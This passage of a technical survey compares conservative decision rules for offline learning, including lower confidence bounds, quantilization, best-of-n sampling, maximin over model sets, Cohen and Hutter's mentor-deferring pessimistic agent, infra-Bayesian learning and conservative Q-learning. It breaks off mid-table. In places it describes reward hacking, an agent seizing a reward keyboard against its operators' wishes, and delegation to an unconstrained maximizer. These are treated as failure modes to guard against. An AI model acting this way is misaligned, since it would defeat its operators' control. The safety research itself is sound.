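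The rules do behave differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well when the data covers at least one good action, while optimism does well when the data covers all the bad ones, so that only good actions remain uncertain. The second condition is harder to meet. Suppose there are ten actions, and a random five have unlimited data while the other five have one record each. Xiao and colleagues' result implies that pessimism has a lower loss bound than optimism in at least 99.6 percent of such cases. With two actions, the guaranteed figure is only 50 percent. In their simulations, pessimism likewise soon became the best of the three rules on nearly all the sampled problems as the number of actions grew.

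Xiao and colleagues prove that no rule for offline choice comes within a constant factor of the best on every individual problem. With two actions, a rule that favors one of them does extremely well whenever that action is better, and the preference can be mild enough to keep the worst-case loss acceptable. One such rule exists for each action. Any single rule does far worse than one of these two rules, and the ratio between their losses grows without limit as data accumulates.

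Pessimism does outperform plain maximization and optimism under a weighted criterion. For each problem, the criterion divides a rule's expected loss by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value if that action were already known. For the lower-confidence-bound rule, this ratio never exceeds a constant times √log N. For plain maximization and optimism, it can be larger by any factor. The criterion gives more weight to losses on problems where the data describes the best action well.

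This is consistent with the results on coverage. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) explain in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* that Rashidinejad and colleagues fix the coverage of the best action before looking for the worst case, whereas Xiao and colleagues do not. Another reason for pessimism, they add, is that it competes well with the policy that produced the data, which is often the one already in use. But if the system can keep learning after deployment, optimism does better in the long run, because pessimism may never try a good action that appears rarely or never in the logged data.

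Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, object to lower confidence bounds more directly. They hold the dataset fixed, put a probability distribution on the true rewards, and judge a choice by how much worse than the best action it could be at a given confidence level. An action whose reward is uncertain may be excellent, so avoiding it can increase this loss.

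For example, suppose one action is certainly worth 0.50, and the value of another is normally distributed with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.20. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.50 and 0.35, so the rule picks the certain action. With 95 percent confidence, the loss relative to the better action is at most about 0.38 for the certain action and 0.28 for the uncertain one. Petrik and colleagues propose minimizing a bound on this loss, and their method may randomize among actions as a hedge.

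The objection is decisive if the aim is to avoid missing a better action. For conservatism, the first inequality in the proof is more relevant because it gives a lower bound on the chosen action's true value. The lower-confidence-bound rule picks the action for which this bound is highest. In the example, that action gives 0.50 for certain, and the designers may prefer it even though another action could be better.

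### Every guarantee assumes a valid margin

The one-step proof uses the margins of only two actions, â and a*. But the rule picks â by searching over all the actions, so one bad action with too small a margin can be enough to make the rule fail. If a model gave its prediction for D a margin of 0.20, D's bound would be 0.79 and the rule would choose D. If D's true value were 0.30, that choice would be worse than either A or B.

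A margin can also fail when it depends on a noise estimate from few records. *Is Offline Decision Making Possible with Only Few Samples?* (2024) describes margins that scale with the noise in each action's rewards, and notes that the observed standard deviation can be used when the true noise is unknown. Suppose the four rewards for C were 0.93, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.97. Their standard deviation is 0.018, so subtracting one standard error leaves a bound of 0.941, and C wins easily. But if C gives a reward of 0 three times in ten and 0.95 otherwise, there is a 24 percent chance that four records will include no failures. C's true value would then be 0.665, below the estimate for B.

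Jin and colleagues let data collectors choose actions in any way, even adversarially, but assume that each recorded reward and next state follow the real environment's distribution for the recorded state and action. Hospital records can violate this assumption. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to patients who looked stronger, and the records omit how patients looked, the average recorded outcome will make the treatment seem more effective than it is. Adding more records of the same kind would shrink the margin without correcting this error.

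The linear margin also requires rewards and transitions to be linear in the chosen features. Steier warns that applying such bounds to arbitrary neural-network features can create misleading confidence. He suggests fitting value functions on data from a random policy and checking whether their errors on held-out data grow with the number of steps. If they do, the linear model is wrong. How offline learning behaves under a wrong model is still poorly understood.

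Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that, for neural networks in general, the only uncertainty function anyone could implement was the trivial one, which assumes maximum uncertainty everywhere. Practical systems therefore use estimated margins, such as ensemble disagreement, but the proofs do not automatically hold for these estimates.

Even a valid margin covers only errors in estimating the logged reward, which is a proxy for the true reward. If annotators consistently prefer confident answers to correct ones, many comparisons give a precise estimate of that preference and a small margin, but the lower confidence bound does not correct the difference between the proxy and the true reward.

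## Quantilization: sampling from the better part of trusted behavior

A lower confidence bound can fail because its margin is too small or because the logged reward differs from the true one. A quantilizer limits the harm from both errors without estimating either. It starts from a base distribution of behavior that the designers already trust, such as people's past choices. It ranks actions from this distribution by score and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it approaches maximizing the score over the actions that the base distribution might take.

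Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the rule in a 2016 paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced and summarized.

### The cost bound

Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base. The quantilizer sets its own probability π(a) in three steps:

1. It sorts the actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. It goes down the list and gives each action probability p(a)/q until the total reaches 1.
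3. The action at the cutoff gets only what is left, and all lower actions get 0.

No action gets more than p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base. The proof assumes only that the cost is nonnegative, so the bound covers harms nobody has thought of. If the base causes an accident once in 10,000 choices, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one at most once in 100.

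Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected score. The bound must hold for every possible cost, including one that is 1 for a single action a and 0 for all others. For that cost, the bound caps the probability of a at p(a)/q, and a can be any action. The quantilizer maximizes expected score under these caps because it gives actions their maximum probability, starting with the highest-scoring, until the total reaches 1. A designer who knows something about the costs can do better, for example by excluding an action known to be harmful.

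The cost can also be the amount by which an action's score exceeds its true value. If this overestimate averages k under the base distribution, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's expected true value is therefore at least its expected score minus k/q.

This reasoning fails if underestimates can cancel overestimates in the average. Suppose half of the base's actions are worth 10 more than their scores and half are worth 10 less. The average error is 0, but the top tenth by score might consist entirely of actions worth 10 less than their scores. Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that if true value can exceed the score by at most b, the guarantee falls by a further (1/q − 1)b, which is 9b for q = 0.1. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation keeps a guarantee.

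### The four logged actions again

In the four-action example, the log contained A 1,000 times, B 100 times, C four times and D never, while their estimated values ran in the opposite order. A quantilizer with the logging frequencies as its base distribution and q = 0.1 multiplies the probabilities of C and B by ten and gives A the remainder. It picks B about 91 percent of the time, A 6 percent and C 4 percent. It never picks D, which has the highest estimate but a base probability of 0.

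The lower-confidence-bound rule always picks B with the smaller margin and always picks A with the larger one. Always picking B makes B 11 times as likely as it is in the log. This ratio is B's coverage coefficient, and a quantilizer keeps its own coverage coefficient at or below 1/q.

The quantilizer uses no margin, so errors in the margins don't affect it. It never picks D and picks C only 4 percent of the time, even with the faulty margins that made the lower-confidence-bound rule pick D or C. The cap also applies to groups of options. In the example with sixty worthless options, a penalized maximizer picked one of the three with underestimated uncertainty about 60 percent of the time. A quantilizer with a uniform base picks one of them at most 50 percent of the time for q = 0.1 and at most 25 percent for q = 0.2, whatever their scores.

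A drawback of quantilizers is that their choices do not depend on the amount of evidence. If the log had ten times as many records of every action, with the same averages, C would then have the highest lower confidence bound under the Hoeffding margin, at 0.70 against 0.65 for B. The quantilizer would still pick C only 4 percent of the time, because the proportions in the log would not have changed. Buckman and colleagues found the same weakness in penalties for distance from the logging policy.

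### What to trust as the base

Suppose a heap of 1,000 apples contains one rotten apple, which happens to look the best. A maximizer always takes it. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses at random among the ten best-looking apples, so it takes the rotten one 10 percent of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses among the best-looking 100 and takes it 1 percent of the time. The designers don't have to vouch for any particular apple, as long as nearly all of them are good.

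A trusted base distribution can be hard to find. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using a generative model as the base, prompted for a good person's plan for the task. The model may instead produce the plan of someone who only thinks they are good. A uniform distribution over outcomes is easy to define, but there is no reason to trust it. The power-seeking results in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) apply to quantilization from a uniform base, among other decision rules.

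A safe base may also be too weak for the task. If it produces a working solution once in a million attempts, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to find one reliably. The bound on the quantilizer's expected cost is then a million times the base's expected cost.

Designers who can tolerate an average overestimate of r can set q = k/r, but they rarely know k. Lowering q may seem to improve results for a while and then cause a sudden failure.

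Another worry is that a quantilizer might hand the task to a maximizer, since it has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize. MIRI replies that it will avoid doing so if such delegation is very unusual under the base distribution. Under the cap, if delegation of this kind occurs once in a million decisions in the base distribution, a 0.01-quantilizer delegates this way at most once in 10,000.

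### Many small steps can add up to a large departure

The cap applies to a single choice. If a system quantilizes separately at each of T steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution. For ten steps with q = 0.1, that factor is ten billion.

For example, suppose an agent plays two independent games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8. Quantilizing each game separately means drawing both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1, for an average total of 1.875. Under the base distribution, both numbers fall in this range once in 64 tries, so a harm that occurs only when they do becomes 64 times as likely. Quantilizing the pair as a single choice means drawing from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. Expected harm rises by a factor of at most 8, but the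 average total falls to about 1.67.

If the games are independent and the total cost is the sum of the costs from each game, quantilizing each game separately keeps the factor 1/q. But costs can depend on combinations of actions. Suppose a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each trade as a 0 or 1 and, after a million trades, runs the result as a program. Each trade is ordinary, with a base probability of one half, yet a particular sequence could encode a dangerous program. A safety test that checked each trade separately would not rule out that sequence, although independent quantilization would not produce it.

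### Rewards that are wrong in a few states

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, applied quantilization to rewards that are badly wrong in some states, for example because of a faulty sensor. In these corrupt states, an agent may observe the maximum reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. Their main result rests on three assumptions:

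- At most a share ε of the states are corrupt.
- The agent can reach every state and can stay in any state it chooses.
- High true rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

The agent first visits every state. It then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. By the third assumption, at least a share 1 − δ of all states are truly worth δ or more, so the agent picks a corrupt state with probability at most ε/(1 − δ). Its average true reward is therefore at least

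δ · (1 − ε/(1 − δ)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)². If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per step relative to the best possible policy. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward and a Bayesian agent that tries to maximize true reward can both lose almost everything.

The second assumption rarely holds outside toy problems. Everitt and colleagues also give a version for agents that must keep moving, but its bound is often much weaker. They warn that sampling from high-reward policies in general would not help, because many of them may collect their reward from the same corrupt state.

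They tested the simpler agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good tiles were worth 0.9. With four good tiles, ordinary Q-learning averaged a true reward of 0.009, and the quantilizer with δ = 0.8 averaged 0.77. With one good tile, the same quantilizer averaged only 0.05, although choosing equally often between that tile and the corrupt one would average 0.45. Lowering δ to 0.2 raised the quantilizer's average to 0.38. Results varied widely between runs.

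Carey tried harder tasks with human demonstrations as the base. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, while the true reward was for staying up and moving forward. Reinforcement learning on the proxy made the robot lean and fall over. Quantilizers, trained to imitate only the best-scoring demonstrations, achieved more true reward than the optimizers in all three tasks. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including Video Pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A trained network only approximates a quantilizer, so the guarantee may not carry over.

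### Best-of-n is nearly a quantilizer

Best-of-n sampling raises a response's probability by at most a factor of n, because it can return only responses it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given response at least once in n draws is at most n times its base probability. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) states the same limit. The expected cost of best-of-n is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution, just as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

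Best-of-n and quantilization distribute probability differently below the cap. Let F be the base probability of scoring no higher than a given response, and F⁻ the probability of scoring strictly lower. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that best-of-n returns that response with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ when no two responses have the same score. If every response is rare, this is about n · Fⁿ⁻¹ times its base probability, a ratio that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also gives. For n = 10, the ratio is 10 for the best response and about 0.02 for a median one. A 0.1-quantilizer uses a ratio of 10 throughout the top tenth and 0 below it. Best-of-10 returns a response from outside the top tenth about 35 percent of the time. On the four logged actions, it would pick B 59 percent of the time, A 37 percent and C 4 percent. Drawing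 100 responses and choosing at random among the ten best has the same cap of 10 and comes closer to the quantilizer than best-of-10 does.

Since best-of-n compares whole responses, the cap does not multiply with each word. It does loosen as n grows, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) includes an example with five possible outputs:

| Output | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
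|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base averages a true reward of 0.31. Best-of-n raises this to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, but it gets 0.29 at n = 100 and approaches 0.10 as n grows further, because it almost always returns e. A quantilizer with q = 0.2 gets 0.79 by choosing among c, d and e in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01 it gets 0.25, less than best-of-100. Quantilization therefore also overoptimizes when q is too small, and the cost bound can't be used to find where this begins.

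Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, the chance of beating a response from the base, if the reward model usually ranks pairs of base responses correctly. If n is too large, best-of-n still exploits the reward model's errors. They propose penalizing a policy for any probability it gives a response above M times the response's base probability, and prove that performance then does not decline as n grows. A quantilizer with q = 1/M never incurs this penalty. Related methods limit the chi-squared divergence from the base instead.

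Soft best-of-n picks one of n candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies it alongside ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applied it to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. With 75 candidates per choice, it reduced reward hacking only modestly, and no single degree of softness was best for both safe completion and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error.

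## Worst-case optimization over a set of possible models

Quantilization needs no description of how a score might be wrong. Worst-case optimization starts from one. The designers define an uncertainty set, the collection of models they regard as consistent with the data, where each model predicts the rewards and events that follow from any action. For every policy, the system finds the model in the set under which that policy does worst. It then chooses the policy whose worst result is best. If J(π, m) is the expected total reward of policy π under model m, the rule is

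max over π of [min over m of J(π, m)].

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this rule, known as maximin, in the 1940s. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms about the preferences of someone whose beliefs form a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

Robust Markov decision processes extend the rule to tasks with many steps. The transition probabilities may lie anywhere within a stated tolerance, and the policy has to do well under the least favorable ones. Cohen and Hutter object that this approach requires approximate knowledge of every state. To get that knowledge from experience, a system would have to visit the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

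### A penalty is a worst case over separate intervals

Suppose the uncertainty set contains every combination of rewards in which the reward of each action a lies between r̂(a) − Γ(a) and r̂(a) + Γ(a). In the worst model for action a, its reward is r̂(a) − Γ(a), whatever the other rewards are. Maximin therefore picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound, so subtracting the penalty Γ(a) can be read as taking the worst case over this set.

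With margins of 1/√n, the logged actions A, B and C have the following intervals, cut off at the maximum reward of 1:

| Action | Lowest value | Highest value | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.568 | 0.632 | 0.432 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| C | 0.450 | 1.000 | 0.350 |

Maximin picks B. The last column is for a different rule, minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of an action under a model is how far it falls short of the best action under that model. Minimax regret picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of choosing B can reach 0.400, if B is worth 0.600 and C is worth 1. The regret of choosing C is at most 0.350, when C is worth 0.450 and B is worth 0.800. The rule picks C, which has only four records, because C might be excellent and passing it up would then count as a loss.

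The minimax-regret choice also depends on which other actions are available. Action D has no records and could be worth anything from 0 to 1. If D is also available, the maximum regret of C rises to 0.550, while that of B stays at 0.400. The minimax-regret choice then changes from C to B, even though D itself is not chosen. Under maximin, adding a third action never reverses the ranking of the other two.

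*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies regret to multi-step tasks and shows that minimax regret is the same whether the adversary picks one decision process or a probability distribution over several. Maximin fits conservatism better because minimax regret, like the method of Petrik and colleagues, guards against missing a better option.

### The choice of set

Separate intervals ignore any relation between errors. Suppose treatment X is worth 0.5 + u and treatment Y is worth 0.5 − u, where u is unknown but lies between −0.3 and 0.3. Separate intervals guarantee only 0.2 for either treatment, or for a coin flip between them. But the two values always sum to 1, so the coin flip is worth 0.5 on average. A set of models that includes this relation gives a better guarantee from the same data.

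Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) show in an appendix to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* that several familiar methods amount to maximin over different sets of models. One group, which includes BCQ, considers only next actions that the data supports. In idealized form, this is maximin over a set in which the recorded averages are exactly right, while any unlogged action may bring the lowest possible reward forever. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the worst-case value of an unlogged action is −100. Because this set allows no uncertainty about actions with few records, maximin in the four-action example would treat C's average of 0.95 as exact and choose C.

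Other methods allow any model whose predictions are close, on average over the data, to those of a fitted model. An uncertainty penalty corresponds to a softer version, in which an adversary may pick any model but is penalized according to how far that model is from the fitted one.

Optimizing for the worst case can be too pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (2022) softens the rule by drawing N models from a belief distribution and using the k-th lowest of their values. With N = 10, setting k = 1 gives the lowest of the ten values, and setting k = 3 gives the third lowest.

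A set can also be too small if the environment changes between data collection and deployment, and more data will not fix this. Zhang, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Robustness*, propose "double pessimism", which allows for both this mismatch and limited data.

### One worst case for the whole policy

Pessimistic value iteration subtracts a margin at every state and action. It therefore assumes that every estimate along a policy's path is too high at once, which may be impossible in any single environment. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take one worst case for the policy as a whole. Their method, whose steps *OPRIDE* (2026) sets out, evaluates each candidate policy π as follows:

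1. For a possible value function q, it measures how far q(s, a) is from r + γq(s′, π(s′)) over the recorded steps, using squared error.
2. It keeps the functions that fit the data to within a chosen tolerance.
3. It scores π by the lowest value that any of these functions gives to the starting state.

The system then chooses the policy with the highest score. A function's low value at one state must be consistent with its values at the next, so the minimum cannot combine contradictory errors.

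The guarantee requires that the Bellman update of any function in the class also be in the class. Xie and colleagues note that methods that subtract a margin at each point have no guarantee under that condition alone. If values are linear in d features and there are few actions, their method also needs less data than an earlier margin-subtracting method, by a factor of order d. However, it is harder to compute, because it requires a separate search over value functions for each policy.

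### Choosing the set by belief

Cohen and Hutter's agent, which can defer to a human mentor, builds its uncertainty set using the posterior probabilities of world-models. It starts with a countable collection of models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward that may depend on the entire history. The agent assigns every model a positive prior probability and updates by Bayes' rule. It then adds models to the set, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that controls its pessimism. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over the set, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

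Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. An untried plan is worth 0.9 under the three most probable models and 0 under the last, while a familiar plan is worth 0.6 under all four. With β = 0.9, the set contains three models, and the agent prefers the untried plan. With β = 0.96, it contains all four, and the agent prefers the familiar one.

The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs and computes the value X of the mentor's behavior in that world. It defers if X exceeds its own worst-case value Y plus a random positive number Z. For example, if Z is uniform between 0 and 2, X is 0.7 and Y is 0.5, the agent defers 10 percent of the time. It also defers whenever Y is 0.

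### The theorem on unprecedented events

Let E be an event that has never happened. Consider a model that matches the real world until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterward, and let w be its prior probability. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

the agent never takes an action that makes E happen for the first time. The proof has four steps:

1. Until E happens, the zero-reward model predicts everything exactly as well as the true model. The ratio of their probabilities therefore stays fixed.
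2. The true model's probability is unlikely ever to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to 1/c of its prior is at most 1/c, and the same holds for the zero-reward model while E has not happened.
3. Whenever the zero-reward model's probability exceeds 1 − β, the set must contain it, because all the other models together have a probability below β.
4. Any policy that would now cause E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses a policy with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, defers.

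The designers do not have to define E or even think of it. They only need to include enough models, which requires a limit on how hard it is to compute whether E has happened. It also follows that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes less likely to take an action the mentor would never take.

The theorem covers actions that cause E immediately. Cohen notes in a post about the work that "taking an action that will eventually cause E" is itself an event, so the theorem can apply to it too, but that this event may be harder to compute than E, so the guarantee may not cover it.

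Another gap appears when the mentor flips a fair coin at every step, with heads earning a reward of 1 and tails 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is. An observer testing whether the flips are fair will therefore eventually be 99 percent sure that they are not. If the mentor made every choice, this would probably never happen. Together with the safety theorem, the result implies that for β close to 1, the action that finally convinces the observer is very probably one of the mentor's flips. The agent can thus create a situation in which an ordinary act by the mentor causes the unprecedented event.

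### Doing at least as well as the mentor

The other main theorem shows that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, up to an arbitrarily small gap, and the probability of deferring falls to 0. If the mentor still seemed to do much better, the agent would keep deferring and would learn what the mentor's behavior achieves. The models in the agent's set would all come to give the same predictions about that behavior, so the behavior's worst-case value would approach its true value. The agent would then choose either that behavior or something with a higher worst-case value.

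Both theorems assume that the true environment is among the agent's world-models. The performance theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy is among the agent's mentor-models and that actual rewards always exceed some positive minimum. It compares the agent's and mentor's policies from the agent's current position, so an earlier mistake could still have left both with poor prospects. It also sets no time limit. Cohen and Hutter explain that the usual bounds on total loss can't hold in general environments, because these can contain traps from which no policy recovers.

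### Would a trustworthy setting ever act?

The safety bound may require extreme pessimism. If the zero-reward model has a prior of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 percent requires 1 − β to be at most one in 100 million. Complicated events require even more pessimism. Letting the mentor act first helps by making the true model more probable, but it does not change the ratio between that model's probability and the zero-reward model's.

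At such a setting, the agent considers even very improbable models, and for almost any new action, some model may predict disaster. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen's post, worried that an agent pessimistic enough to be trusted might always defer and so be useless. In theory it cannot defer forever, since the probability of deferring falls to 0 for every β below 1. But there is no limit on how long this takes, so the agent could still defer for too long to be useful in practice.

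Cohen largely accepts the objection. He writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting, and that at a safe setting it might never become much better than a human. This is one of his main reasons for doubting the approach. Another is that nobody can compute the agent's policy for a rich collection of models.

Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful that the agent would be useful. Roughly speaking, an agent with β = 0.99 should be able to exploit any pattern that is more than 99 percent likely to be real, and they suspect that people very often miss such patterns. However, at β = 0.99 the safety bound guarantees nothing unless the zero-reward model has a prior above 1 percent. The case for usefulness and the proof of safety therefore apply to very different settings.

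Cohen thinks a much lower β might prevent one important failure. Suppose an agent has two models of its reward. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied its operators are. In the other, it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. If only the keyboard matters, the agent can get more reward by seizing it. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models in its set gives seizing the keyboard a low value, because doing so would displease the operators. Cohen and Hutter stress that this argument is informal.

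As a practical approximation, Cohen suggests an adversary that searches for a simple model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. The adversary might not find the worst such model, so a planner that searches hard enough might select plans whose flaws the adversary missed.

### When no model in the set is true

If the set of models doesn't include the true environment, Bayes' rule still concentrates probability on the models that predict the data best. These models may all be wrong about the same untested action, in which case the minimum over them is wrong too. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 introduction to the problem, calls such an environment non-realizable and describes this as the most realistic case because the world is so complex.

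Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, gave a reason to expect this in an interview with AXRP (2021). An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. An environment that contains the agent, or others like it, is then too complex to be one of them. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a related problem with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a class H. A strategy that does well against everything in H may be outside H, and if Bob plays one that is, Alice's assumption is false.

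Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a coauthor presented in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), replaces complete models with partial ones. Each hypothesis assigns every action a set of probability distributions, and the outcome may come from any distribution in that set, possibly a different one each time. For example, a hypothesis could fix how a robot's gripper moves objects but leave open how people will react. Reality only has to satisfy the constraints of one hypothesis, so the agent does not need an exact model of the people.

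Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applied this to repeated one-step choices. If h is a true hypothesis, the standard of comparison is

V = max over actions of [min over the distributions that h allows of the expected reward].

Regret after T rounds is T · V minus the expected total reward. So a learner with low regret comes close, on average, to the best reward that h guarantees. If several hypotheses are true, the learner comes close to the highest of their guarantees.

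### Recent results on infra-Bayesian learning

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to tasks with many steps. They prove that with S states, A actions and episodes of length H, regret over T episodes grows no faster than H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average regret per episode shrinks toward 0. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

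Kosoy and Pathak have since given an efficient algorithm for a special case, in which actions and outcomes are points in two balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints linking them. Its regret again grows roughly as √T, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a generalized triangle), make it NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for every case is very unlikely to exist. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy once the true hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

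Their algorithm starts with a narrow, favorable hypothesis about what the environment can do. It plays the action with the best worst-case outcome under that hypothesis, and widens the hypothesis when the average outcome falls outside it. The algorithm is thus pessimistic about what the environment will do under a given hypothesis but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. Because of this optimism, it may try an unprecedented action to learn what happens, which Cohen and Hutter's agent would avoid.

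Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this kind, for small one-step problems. In one test, two actions paid 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying action also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to the world being risky and planned for the worse case. Greedy Bayesian agents started with a probability:

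| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the damage from a badly wrong prior, but its caution lost it reward when nearly all worlds were safe. Its regret of 39.6 there equals the regret from choosing the worse action 99 times. The test does not show what happens when the true world is missing from an agent's hypotheses, because both agents included the risky world in theirs. The Bayesian agent erred by giving the risky world too little probability.

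## Conservative Q-learning: lowering the values of unlogged actions

Worst-case optimization needs a set of plausible models, and lower confidence bounds need valid margins. Both are hard to obtain for the neural networks that most practical systems use. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) works without either. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) changes the loss that trains the Q-function so that actions with little or no support in the data receive low values. The change adds about 20 lines of code to a standard algorithm and requires no estimate of uncertainty and no separate model of the behavior policy that produced the data.

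### Three terms in the loss

Training alternates between fitting the Q-function to the data and moving the policy π toward actions with high Q-values. CQL changes the fitting step, which minimizes a loss with three terms:

1. The Bellman term is the ordinary loss. For each recorded step (s, a, r, s′), it is half the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where the current policy chooses a′.
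2. The push-down term adds α times the average Q-value of actions drawn from a chosen distribution μ, at states from the dataset. Minimizing it lowers the values of the actions that μ favors.
3. The push-up term subtracts α times the average Q-value of the logged actions. Minimizing it raises their values.

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. If μ matches the logging policy, the push-down and push-up terms cancel and only the Bellman term remains.

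For the penalty to be useful, μ should favor the actions that the policy is likely to choose. One option is to set μ = π. The main version of CQL instead picks the μ that maximizes the average Q-value plus a bonus for spreading probability over many actions, which makes μ(a) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). With three actions valued at 1, 1 and 5, this μ puts 96 percent of its probability on the third. The penalty therefore falls mostly on the actions with the highest current Q-values, unless they are also common in the data.

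### What the penalty subtracts

In a small problem, a table can hold a separate value for every state and action, and the minimum of the loss has an exact formula. Take one state, and let π_β(a) be the logging policy's probability of action a and T(a) the average Bellman target for that action. Apart from a constant, the state's contribution to the loss is proportional to

Σ [α(μ(a) − π_β(a)) · Q(a) + ½ π_β(a) · (Q(a) − T(a))²],

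where the sum runs over all actions. The squared error carries the factor π_β(a) because the data contains each action in that proportion. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(a) is zero:

α(μ(a) − π_β(a)) + π_β(a) · (Q(a) − T(a)) = 0.

Solving for Q(a) gives

Q(a) = T(a) − α(μ(a)/π_β(a) − 1).

Each update lowers the value of actions that are more common under μ than in the log and raises the value of those that are less common. If the log never contains an action that μ might choose, no squared error limits how far its value falls, and the push-down term drives it toward minus infinity. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case from their proofs by assuming that every action has some probability under the logging policy.

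With μ = π, the average reduction over the new policy's actions is

α · Σ π(a) · (π(a)/π_β(a) − 1) = α · Σ (π(a) − π_β(a))² / π_β(a).

The two sums are equal because both simplify to Σ π(a)²/π_β(a) − 1. The sum on the right is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the logging policy, which is also used in penalties for language models. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

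For example, suppose a state has two actions and α = 0.1:

| Action | Logging probability | New probability | Ratio minus 1 | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
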